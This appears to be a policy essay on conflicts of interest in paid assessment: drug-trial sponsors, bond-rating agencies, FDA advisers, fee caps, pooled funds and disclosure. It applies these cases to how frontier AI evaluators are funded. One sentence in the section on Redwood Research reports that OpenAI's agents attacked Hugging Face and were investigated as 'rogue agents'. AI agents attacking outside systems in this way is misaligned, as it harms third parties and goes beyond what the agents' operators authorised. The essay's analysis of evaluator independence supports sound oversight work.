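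The medical evidence covers thousands of studies, but nobody assigned their sponsors at random. Companies may fund trials of the products most likely to succeed, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, called the findings "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results, which seems too strong for the results on effectiveness alone. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, because picking a better drug should not make anyone describe its trial less accurately.

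### When a rating agency changed its customers

Bond ratings allow a closer look at cause and effect because two agencies often rate the same bond. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's used to sell its ratings to investors, who want accurate warnings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issue the bonds, which want high ratings so they can borrow more cheaply. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

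Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Standard and Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard and Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy could not explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

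A 2011 summary of the research, which covered corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. This matches the inequality, in which the temptation to soften findings grows with the business at stake.

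The comparison cannot show which ratings were right. Moody's ratings were a benchmark for measuring change, and they may have been too generous, or Standard and Poor's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* supports the second possibility. It studied the same switches and found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. A contract with the issuer may give an agency private information, some of which will be good news.

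Payment might both give an agency better information and make it more lenient, and the two effects would be hard to separate in a study of average ratings. Better information does not obviously explain why ratings rose for the bonds with the highest fees, although large issuers may also have had more information to share. The switch also happened only once, at one company in the 1970s, so another change at Standard and Poor's that year could have contributed to the rise.

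Charging investors does not guarantee accuracy either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold extra capital against bonds with low ratings, so they prefer an agency that rates higher-yielding bonds generously.

Owners may influence ratings without paying a fee. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) examined two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, that together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than Standard and Poor's to companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider where they held larger stakes or had held them for longer. The researchers found no sign that Moody's ratings of these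 companies were better informed.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Many of these experts have earned money from the maker of the drug under review, its competitors, or both. Researchers can use these differences to study which ties affect votes.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members with no ties. If members without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the maker, members with those ties would have a chance of about 60%. Members who sat on an advisory board for the maker and for none of its competitors had 4.97 times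 the odds, or a chance of about 83% on the same assumption.

Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds of favouring the maker were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. One plausible reason is that a drug's success may hurt a competitor, so someone paid by both has interests on each side. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), members who took speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely to favour the maker than members with no ties.

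Pham-Kanter had no independent measure of how members should have voted, so the extra votes for a drug's maker may have been right or wrong. Companies may also invite experts onto their advisory boards because those experts already think well of their products, in which case the opinion came before the money. The FDA also screens committee members before meetings. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from the US government's audit office, explains that the rules bar members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, and that the FDA checks for this by reviewing a disclosure form. If the screening keeps out the people with the most serious conflicts, the votes will understate the effect such conflicts can have.

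Other researchers got different results from similar data. Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but found them less likely to do so when it used a broader definition. A member's expertise predicted the vote better than either measure of conflict.

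A broad definition probably mixes ties to the maker with ties to its rivals, which may help explain the disagreement. But the evidence on voting members is weaker than Pham-Kanter's large number for advisory boards might suggest. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence of a link between members' conflicts and their votes. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who speak at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of other speakers of giving favourable testimony. But these speakers chose to attend, so a drug's existing supporters may have been more likely both to have ties and to turn up.

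Researchers know less about ties that pass through another organisation. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note that the FDA has focused less on patient and consumer representatives who belong to advocacy groups funded by drug companies. They count such ties but do not test whether the ties affect votes.

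### How far this carries to AI evaluators

These studies strongly suggest that payment by the assessed company does harm, but the size of the effect varies widely. It was very large in Gujarat, where plants could choose among many small auditors and false reports went unchecked, and fairly small at Standard and Poor's, a large company with a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assessors have more reason to be accurate in markets with a few well-known firms. They add that recent American experience shows this incentive is not enough without regulatory oversight.

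AI evaluation is a small market where reputation counts for a lot, but findings are very rarely rechecked. Gujarat's engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant, but an AI evaluator's report may rest on confidential records that no second team will ever see. Even when a test can be repeated, its result may depend on how hard the evaluator tried to get a dangerous result out of the model. An evaluator can make such a report more favorable by stopping early, without writing anything false.

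Another difference is that many AI evaluators, including METR, receive no fee from the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but it may still want the company to invite it back, so access to the next model can take the place of future income in the inequality. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the company controls the terms whether it invites an outside evaluator or hires one.

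The studies of Moody's and of the drug committees suggest that evaluators who refuse fees can still have a conflict of interest through ownership. Moody's gave more favorable ratings to companies in which its own shareholders had invested, and committee members who owned a stake in a drug's maker but in none of its competitors were more likely to vote for the drug. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. An unpaid evaluator who owns such shares could have more money at stake than a paid one who owns none.

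Having several clients makes *L* a smaller share of a paid evaluator's income, but it doesn't give the evaluator a reason to be strict. Standard and Poor's had many clients, and its ratings still rose when they began to pay. All of a rating agency's clients want high ratings, whereas a committee member with ties to rival drug companies has a reason to vote against each company. Apollo Research works for many AI companies, and its position looks closer to the rating agency's, since every AI company would presumably like a reassuring report. Pham-Kanter's results on committee members therefore probably don't show that having many clients protects Apollo.

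No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether funding changes the results of AI evaluations. The closest research counts industry ties or examines their effect on other things. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 natural language processing papers in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) and found that 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than one in three. They did not test whether those papers reached different findings, but they suggest doing so by comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company.

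*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another and make less use of other work. Citation patterns are weak evidence of whether a result is correct. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) is more relevant, although it concerns a neighbouring field. It found that half of the prominent studies it examined had ties to industry, and that these studies covered different topics from the rest. It could not establish whether companies had changed researchers' interests or had picked researchers who already shared theirs. The same selection problem limits the evidence on drug trials and advisory boards.

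Payment by the assessed company can create doubt about a result without proving it wrong, as happened with *FrontierMath*, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded the test and that the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI advertised o3's score on the test as evidence of a breakthrough. It had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems. None of this shows that the score was inflated, but outsiders had no good way to check.

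A proper study would need many cases in which different evaluators examined the same model, and few exist. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and test, and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Companies restrict access to their unreleased models much more tightly. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 could eventually provide some cases, since the assessors have different sources of income. But each has its own agreed scope, and their findings will be comparable only if OpenAI lets at least two of them examine the same thing.

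## Which funding rules protect an assessor?

Funding rules usually protect an assessor either by reducing the income it would lose if it upset a particular payer (*L* in the earlier inequality) or by stopping the payer from deciding who gets the money. Auditors rely mostly on the first method, which they apply through two numerical limits.

### Fee caps

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes the ethics code that auditors in much of the world follow. If a listed company, bank or similar audit client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must tell the people who govern the client and consider having an outside accountant review its work before it signs the second year's opinion. After five years above 15%, the firm normally has to give up the audit.

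The European Union has a similar 15% rule and also limits what auditors can earn from the same client for other work. Once an auditor has sold other services to such a client for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over those years. The EU bans some services, such as bookkeeping. Consulting deserves its own limit because a client annoyed with its auditor can stop buying advice from it without attracting the attention that sacking it would.

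Suppose an AI evaluator has an income of 10 million a year, of which 3 million comes from one AI company. The company's share is 30%, twice the auditors' threshold. If the other 7 million stays the same, the largest fee *x* (in millions) that the evaluator could accept without crossing the threshold is given by

*x* = 0.15 × (7 + *x*)

which makes *x* about 1.24 million. The evaluator would have to turn down almost 1.8 million of work, or raise its other income from 7 million to 17 million. Under the international code, however, it could carry on at 30% for five years, perhaps with an outside reviewer looking over its reports.

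The result also depends on what counts as income, and auditors count only fees. If 4 million of the evaluator's income is grants, its fees total 6 million and the company pays half of them.

The European limit on other services caps them at 70% of assessment fees. If the company pays 1 million a year for assessments and 2 million for advice on its safeguards, the evaluator can keep only 0.7 million of the advisory work. It would then earn 1.7 million of its 8.7 million total from the company, or 19.5%, still over the 15% threshold. If the company pays all 3 million for assessments, the 70% limit has no effect.

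| The evaluator's income of 10 million includes | 15% threshold for one client | 70% limit on other services |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million from company A, all for assessments | Exceeded (30%) | Not exceeded |
| 3 million from company A: 1 million for assessments, 2 million for advice | Exceeded (30%) | Exceeded (200%) |
| 1.4 million from each of five AI companies, all for assessments | Not exceeded (14% each, 70% together) | Not exceeded |
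| 1 million from company A for assessments, with free model use worth 2 million on top | Not exceeded (10%) | Not exceeded |
| 3 million from donors whose wealth is mostly in company A's shares | Not exceeded | Not exceeded |

A broader cap could catch more of these cases. If free model use counted as income, company A's share in the fourth row would be 25%. A limit on the whole industry's share would catch the five companies in the third row. A cap that included gifts from company staff would have caught Transluce, but no cap on income would cover a job offer.

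A strict cap would also be hard to meet in AI. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts to keep each under 15% of its revenue, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similarly small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. These evaluators would need substantial funding from outside the industry to comply. A large consultancy could comply easily, because no single AI company would provide much of its total revenue.

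An auditor's size is poor protection, though, as Arthur Andersen showed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Andersen's failure to confront fraud at the energy company Enron as a warning about financial dependence. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion, so Enron provided well under 1% of it, far below a 15% threshold. The other work came to 108% of the audit fee, far above the limit the EU later adopted. Enron also mattered much more to the partners in Andersen's Houston office than to the firm as a whole. An evaluator could have the same problem if one team's jobs depended on one contract.

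### Pooled funds

A pooled fund goes further than a cap because no company pays its own assessor. The results can differ widely, as they did at two American research bodies that took industry money.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor vehicle manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study what air pollution does to people. Each side traditionally provides about half of the institute's core budget. A research committee of outside scientists, not the sponsors, selects and oversees the studies, and a separate review committee that had no part in choosing them judges the results. The institute publishes its findings with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the findings suit the sponsors.

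The Health Effects Institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them when it tightened its limits in 1997. Industry critics demanded the underlying data. The researchers instead let a team working for the institute reanalyse it, and in 2000 that team reported that the main findings held up. The reanalysis, which vehicle makers had helped to fund, supported stricter regulation of their own products.

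The Council for Tobacco Research began in 1954, when American cigarette manufacturers publicly promised to fund research into smoking and health. It had a board of outside scientists and used company money to give grants to respected universities. But in 1995 Lisa Bero and her colleagues analysed internal tobacco company papers and found that industry lawyers had bypassed the board and chosen many "special projects" themselves, often for their value in defending lawsuits. The manufacturers agreed to close the council as part of their 1998 settlements with American states.

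Much of the work the scientific board approved was sound, but it tended to concern the basic biology of disease more than the harm cigarettes cause. Manufacturers could cite this work as evidence that they were looking for answers, so a grantee could do honest research and still help the industry.

The two bodies differed in who paid as well as in who decided. The companies that funded the tobacco council all wanted the same answer. At the Health Effects Institute, a regulator with different interests paid half, so the institute could have lost that sponsor if a result too obviously pleased the vehicle makers. Similarly, the drug committee members with ties to rival companies voted much like members with no ties. The institute also had no separate channel for a sponsor to commission its own study. Its celebrated reanalysis is a much better record than the tobacco council's, though one study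 doesn't prove that sponsors never influenced the institute's research agenda.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, a pooled fund that would collect perhaps 0.05% of what each leading company spends on equipment and facilities for general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on yearly spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would select the assessors as well as pay them, which is the feature that mattered in the Gujarat example. They would also rotate assessors who work with only one AI company and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

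The proposal is for an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and supply the first money. The Forum is the AI companies' own association, so the fund would share a weakness of the tobacco council, in that most of the money would come from companies hoping for reassuring results. Industry would also help to define who qualifies as an independent assessor. An equal contribution from a government would bring the design closer to that of the Health Effects Institute. Company contributions would also be voluntary. If four companies contributed equally, one that disliked a report could remove a quarter of the budget by leaving.

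### Fees and levies set by law

A legislature can stop companies from leaving by making payment compulsory. Since 1992, American law has required drug manufacturers to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval of a new drug. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The company also can't take its drug to a more lenient American regulator. Fees of this kind now pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs.

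The companies kept some influence over the terms. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the agency will do with the money. The companies have mainly obtained faster reviews. The FDA promises to finish a set share of its reviews by a deadline, which for most standard applications has been about ten months. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

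Reviews became much faster after 1992, but researchers disagree about the effect on safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant link after making corrections. Carpenter's team maintained that the pattern held, and their fuller analysis in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

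Studies of the fee system as a whole have been more favorable. The US government's audit office found in 2002 that the FDA's rate of safety withdrawals had risen only slightly, from about 3.1% of new drugs approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most 56,000 from extra safety problems. Even if both estimates are right, Carpenter's finding could be too, because rushed decisions near a deadline could do harm within a system that does more good overall.

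The risk in the FDA's fee system comes from what the agency promised in return for the fees. None of this evidence suggests that reviewers favour companies because companies pay them. A compulsory fee for testing AI models could have the same flaw if the companies negotiated a short testing period in return for paying.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American audit firms since the Enron scandal, gets most of its budget from a levy that Congress designed. Listed companies pay the levy, which rises with their market value, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget. Audit firms pay comparatively little. The cost ultimately falls on shareholders, who generally benefit from strict inspections.

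An AI levy on the same pattern would charge organisations that rely on AI models and would suffer if the models failed, such as large business customers or insurers. This would be harder to collect than a charge on a few developers, but those paying would have more reason to want the assessor to report problems.

The levy did not protect the audit inspectors from other kinds of influence. Staff who left the oversight board for the audit firm KPMG brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect, and a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG leaked more. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because it had used such information to revise its work before the inspectors arrived.

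### Donor limits and money that passes through a foundation

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends heavily on voluntary contributions and can't fund itself with a levy on industry. In 2016 its member states adopted a framework that sorts outside bodies into companies, charities, philanthropic foundations and universities, and limits what WHO may accept from each. WHO takes nothing from the tobacco and arms industries. It may take money from other companies, but not for its work on norms and standards, where a biased judgment would do the most harm. No programme may come to depend on company money to survive. These limits apply to gifts in kind as well as cash.

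The framework also covers donors who give through another body. If a company has enough influence over a charity or foundation, WHO treats that body as if it were a company. This test depends more on who controls the foundation than on where its wealth is invested. In January 2017 WHO granted "official relations", a formal status for outside partners, to the Gates Foundation, one of its largest donors. Campaign groups had objected that the trust managing the foundation's endowment held investments connected to food and drink companies, whose products WHO advises governments about. The objection had some force whether or not those companies controlled the foundation, because the foundation's future budget depended partly on the value of the trust's investments.

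A foundation can also fail to keep donors away from researchers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a trial to test whether a daily alcoholic drink protects against heart disease. The trial would cost about $100 million over ten years, and five large alcohol companies pledged almost $68 million. They gave the money to the Foundation for the NIH, a separate charity that was supposed to stand between the donors and the scientists.

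In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that the scientists and NIH officials had courted the industry before the foundation became involved. An NIH review confirmed this and found that officials had been in contact with the companies since 2013 and had hidden some of that contact from colleagues. The discussions appeared to have biased the case for the trial towards finding a benefit. The trial was also too small and too short for researchers to learn much about cancer, one of the main risks of drinking. NIH's director ended the trial in June 2018, when it had barely begun to enrol patients.

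The foundation handled the cheques as intended, but the scientists had already discussed the study with the companies. A pooled fund for AI evaluation would have the same weakness if companies could talk to likely assessors about possible tests before the fund chose the assessors or the questions. The fund would need to set its priorities first and record any contact with donors.

### Who pays for AI evaluation now

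Funders outside the AI companies still pay for only a minority of evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which appeared at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, mapped 519 evaluations from 75 system cards (the reports that companies publish about their new models). The companies carried out 68% of the evaluations, leaving about 166 from outside. The same few evaluators appeared repeatedly across different companies, and some had funding from a company whose models they helped to evaluate.

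The evaluators' money also came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, a concentration unlikely to arise by chance. The mapping covers only disclosed funding, so the real network may differ. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who refuses company money has few other sources of funding.

METR has managed to secure independent funding. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR says this independence helps keep its research accurate. But its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says several AI companies let it use their models free for research even when it is not evaluating them.

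An evaluator needs access to an unreleased model to test it, and charging for that access would make testing harder. Free access for unrelated research is more like a gift in kind, which WHO's framework would count. METR could reduce the problem by paying the ordinary price for access used in unrelated research, or by listing its value in METR's accounts so that readers could see how much a company could take away.

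The research group Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath test, has chosen to work with a variety of organisations. According to its *Our funding*, these include large AI companies such as Google, but also government agencies, energy companies, investors and others that AI affects. Some of them would lose money if they relied on an overly flattering account of a model, so their interests may conflict with those of the AI companies.

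Governments also take company money. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. The project started in July 2025 with about £15 million and backers including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund, which had by then reached £27 million. OpenAI said its money would support projects the institute had already selected and would not influence the selection process.

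These are research grants, and the institute doesn't use them to pay for its tests of OpenAI's models. The arrangement is closer to the Health Effects Institute's than to the tobacco council's, since a public body chooses the projects and several sponsors contribute. Still, the officials who run the programme have a new reason to keep OpenAI happy. WHO's rule against dependence would be a sensible test. If the programme could continue without OpenAI's fifth of the money, the institute has less to fear from an argument with the company.

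Some lawmakers have left the choice of auditor with the company. Illinois's new law on advanced AI, as quoted by GovAI, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat, and how well it works will depend largely on whether anyone rechecks the audits.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is the largest known case of an AI company paying its own assessor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

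Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that no other organisation has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale.

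A cap on fees would not restrict this arrangement. If Anthropic paid Accenture its entire $1 billion in equal instalments over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The EU's limit on other services covers the right kind of tie, but it measures what a client pays its auditor, and Accenture also buys from Anthropic and makes money by helping other businesses adopt Claude. A report that frightened those businesses could hurt Accenture's sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on other "significant" business between evaluator and company addresses this more directly, and Accenture would struggle to meet it.

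Anthropic wants evaluators not to depend on it financially. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. It also argued that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI would be valuable in testing, and that Anthropic remained responsible for the safety of its models.

The reply fairly describes the situation in September 2026, but a lack of money can't be what is delaying a pooled fund. Anthropic's expected $200 million a year is at least four times what Koivula and Tlaie would ask of any one company. Anthropic could offer part of that sum to a fund that chose the evaluators, on condition that its competitors did the same.

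### Donors who own part of an AI company

METR's rule on donations covers people who work at leading AI companies, and gifts made at their direction, but not people who have only invested in one. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $548,000 grant to METR in 2025, which Jaan Tallinn funded through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. The exact amount of the grant may be wrong, because Longterm Wiki collects its data from other sources and has flagged this entry as needing attention.

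Dustin Moskovitz's stake is probably the largest of this kind. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving, whose money reached METR by the indirect route Gyges traced. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The report put the couple's original stake in the billions of dollars. They had transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

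The transfer removes the couple's personal gain, which is more than most investors in their position have done. Moskovitz says that they invested "to promote safety, not racing" and has called on Anthropic to slow down, which someone protecting a share price would be unlikely to do. For evaluators, what happens to the money matters more. If the nonprofit still owns the shares and pays for AI safety work, the budget for that work rises and falls with Anthropic's value. If it has sold them, or spends the proceeds on something else, that budget depends much less on Anthropic's value. Outsiders can't tell which is the case because they don't know which nonprofit received the shares.

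Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees who recommend grants to list relationships and financial interests that could influence them. The legal team can have an independent reviewer assess a grant or take the employee off it. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The policy's public summary covers employees but contains no rule about what the organisation's main donors own.

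Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended its role in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said, adding that it did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. His case is stronger because most of the roughly $7 billion the organisation has given away came from a fortune made at Facebook, not from AI shares.

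Berger's best example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving awarded about $36 million in late 2025. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. No public inspectorate had a similar team ready.

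The sources of philanthropic money are changing, though. In 2025, Coefficient Giving raised more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the previous year's amount. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to receive much of the new wealth. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion. If the companies lost half their value, the giving would also halve, possibly when a serious accident had made outside scrutiny more urgent.

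METR's current rule may not address this. If an Anthropic executive gave shares to Coefficient Giving, and its staff then independently chose to support METR, the executive would not have directed the gift. A rule like WHO's, based on who controls the foundation, would probably allow the money too. An evaluator worried about share prices would need to ask its large donors how much of their giving depends on AI companies, and cap the total. It could also ask for several years' funding in advance, in cash, so that a falling share price or an unwelcome report would not immediately affect its budget.

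Ownership can also connect an evaluator to a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard for evaluations bars the assessed company from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would only have to disclose it. American heart specialists are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose drug competes with one under discussion may join the debate but not vote on the affected recommendations.

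A competitor's stake would give Goodfire a reason to be hard on OpenAI, but Goodfire has had ties to OpenAI too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but the possibility of a future sale may still give its shareholders a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's own researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work for the company. These ties would matter mainly to OpenAI if Goodfire were a contractor helping it debug its training, but they would matter much more to the public if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's work as independent evidence that a model was safe.

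## Does disclosure protect an evaluation?

Outsiders know about most of these ties because an evaluator, a donor or a company published them. Publishing a tie doesn't remove it, so disclosure protects an evaluation only if people respond to it. Readers might trust the finding less, people might avoid ties they would be embarrassed to declare, and journalists, rivals or regulators might use declarations to catch someone breaking a rule.

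### Do readers correct for a declared conflict?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Some of their 147 student volunteers guessed how much money each jar held after seeing it briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others could examine the jars closely and advised the guessers.

In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The guessers learned about the conflict in only one of those two groups.

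| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Gap between the two | 2.27 | 3.35 | 6.02 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the guesses were still $1.33 higher than when the conflict was hidden. Disclosure reduced the guessers' earnings and increased the advisers'.

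Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expected guessers to discount their advice may have exaggerated to compensate. They may also have felt that it was acceptable to mislead a guesser who had been warned. Later experiments by Sunita Sah suggest that the second reason depends on the setting. In her 2019 work, disclosure made advice less biased where professional norms required advisers to put the client first.

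An AI evaluator publishes under its own name and wants people to believe its next report, so it has more to lose by exaggerating than an anonymous student did. The guessers are a closer parallel to the report's readers. They knew which way the advice leaned and still didn't fully correct for it. A reader of a Transluce report may not even know which way it might lean, because Anthropic employees who give money to a safety evaluator might want a tough report on Anthropic.

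Expert readers may not correct for disclosed conflicts of interest at all. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John, Loewenstein and two colleagues studied 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Only half the reviewers received the authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations before judging a manuscript.

Seeing authors' conflict-of-interest declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' quality scores. Reviewers who saw them gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. When authors had conflicts to declare, reviewers who saw the declarations scored the manuscript slightly higher (2.96 against 2.85), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

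The Cochrane review of drug trials suggests that the usual quality checks mostly miss a sponsor's influence. If so, the reviewers can't be defended just by saying that they judged the work in front of them, because the influence may not show in the manuscript.

In an experiment published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying both the funder and the quality of the methods. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Company funding reduced their willingness as much for rigorous trials as for weak ones. If people read AI evaluations in the same way, a careful evaluator with a declared financial tie will lose as much trust as a careless one.

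These experiments give little reason to expect readers to adjust correctly for a declared tie. Some readers ignore it, and others discount every report that has one by the same amount. A declaration would be more useful if it identified which findings the tie could have affected, and in which direction.

### Do people avoid ties they would have to declare?

The advisers in the coin experiment couldn't get rid of their conflict. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein published three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many declined when they knew the person they were advising would find out. They did so even when disclosure was voluntary, apparently because they liked being able to declare that they had no conflict.

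The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 is a larger test of disclosure. It requires drug and device companies to report what they give American doctors, and the government has published the figures since 2014. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda estimated in 2021 that publication reduced monthly payments by only 2% on average. Payments fell less among doctors who had been receiving the most.

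Patients are very unlikely to have caused even that small drop. In a 2014 survey by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues, about 65% of patients had recently seen a doctor who took industry payments, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had.

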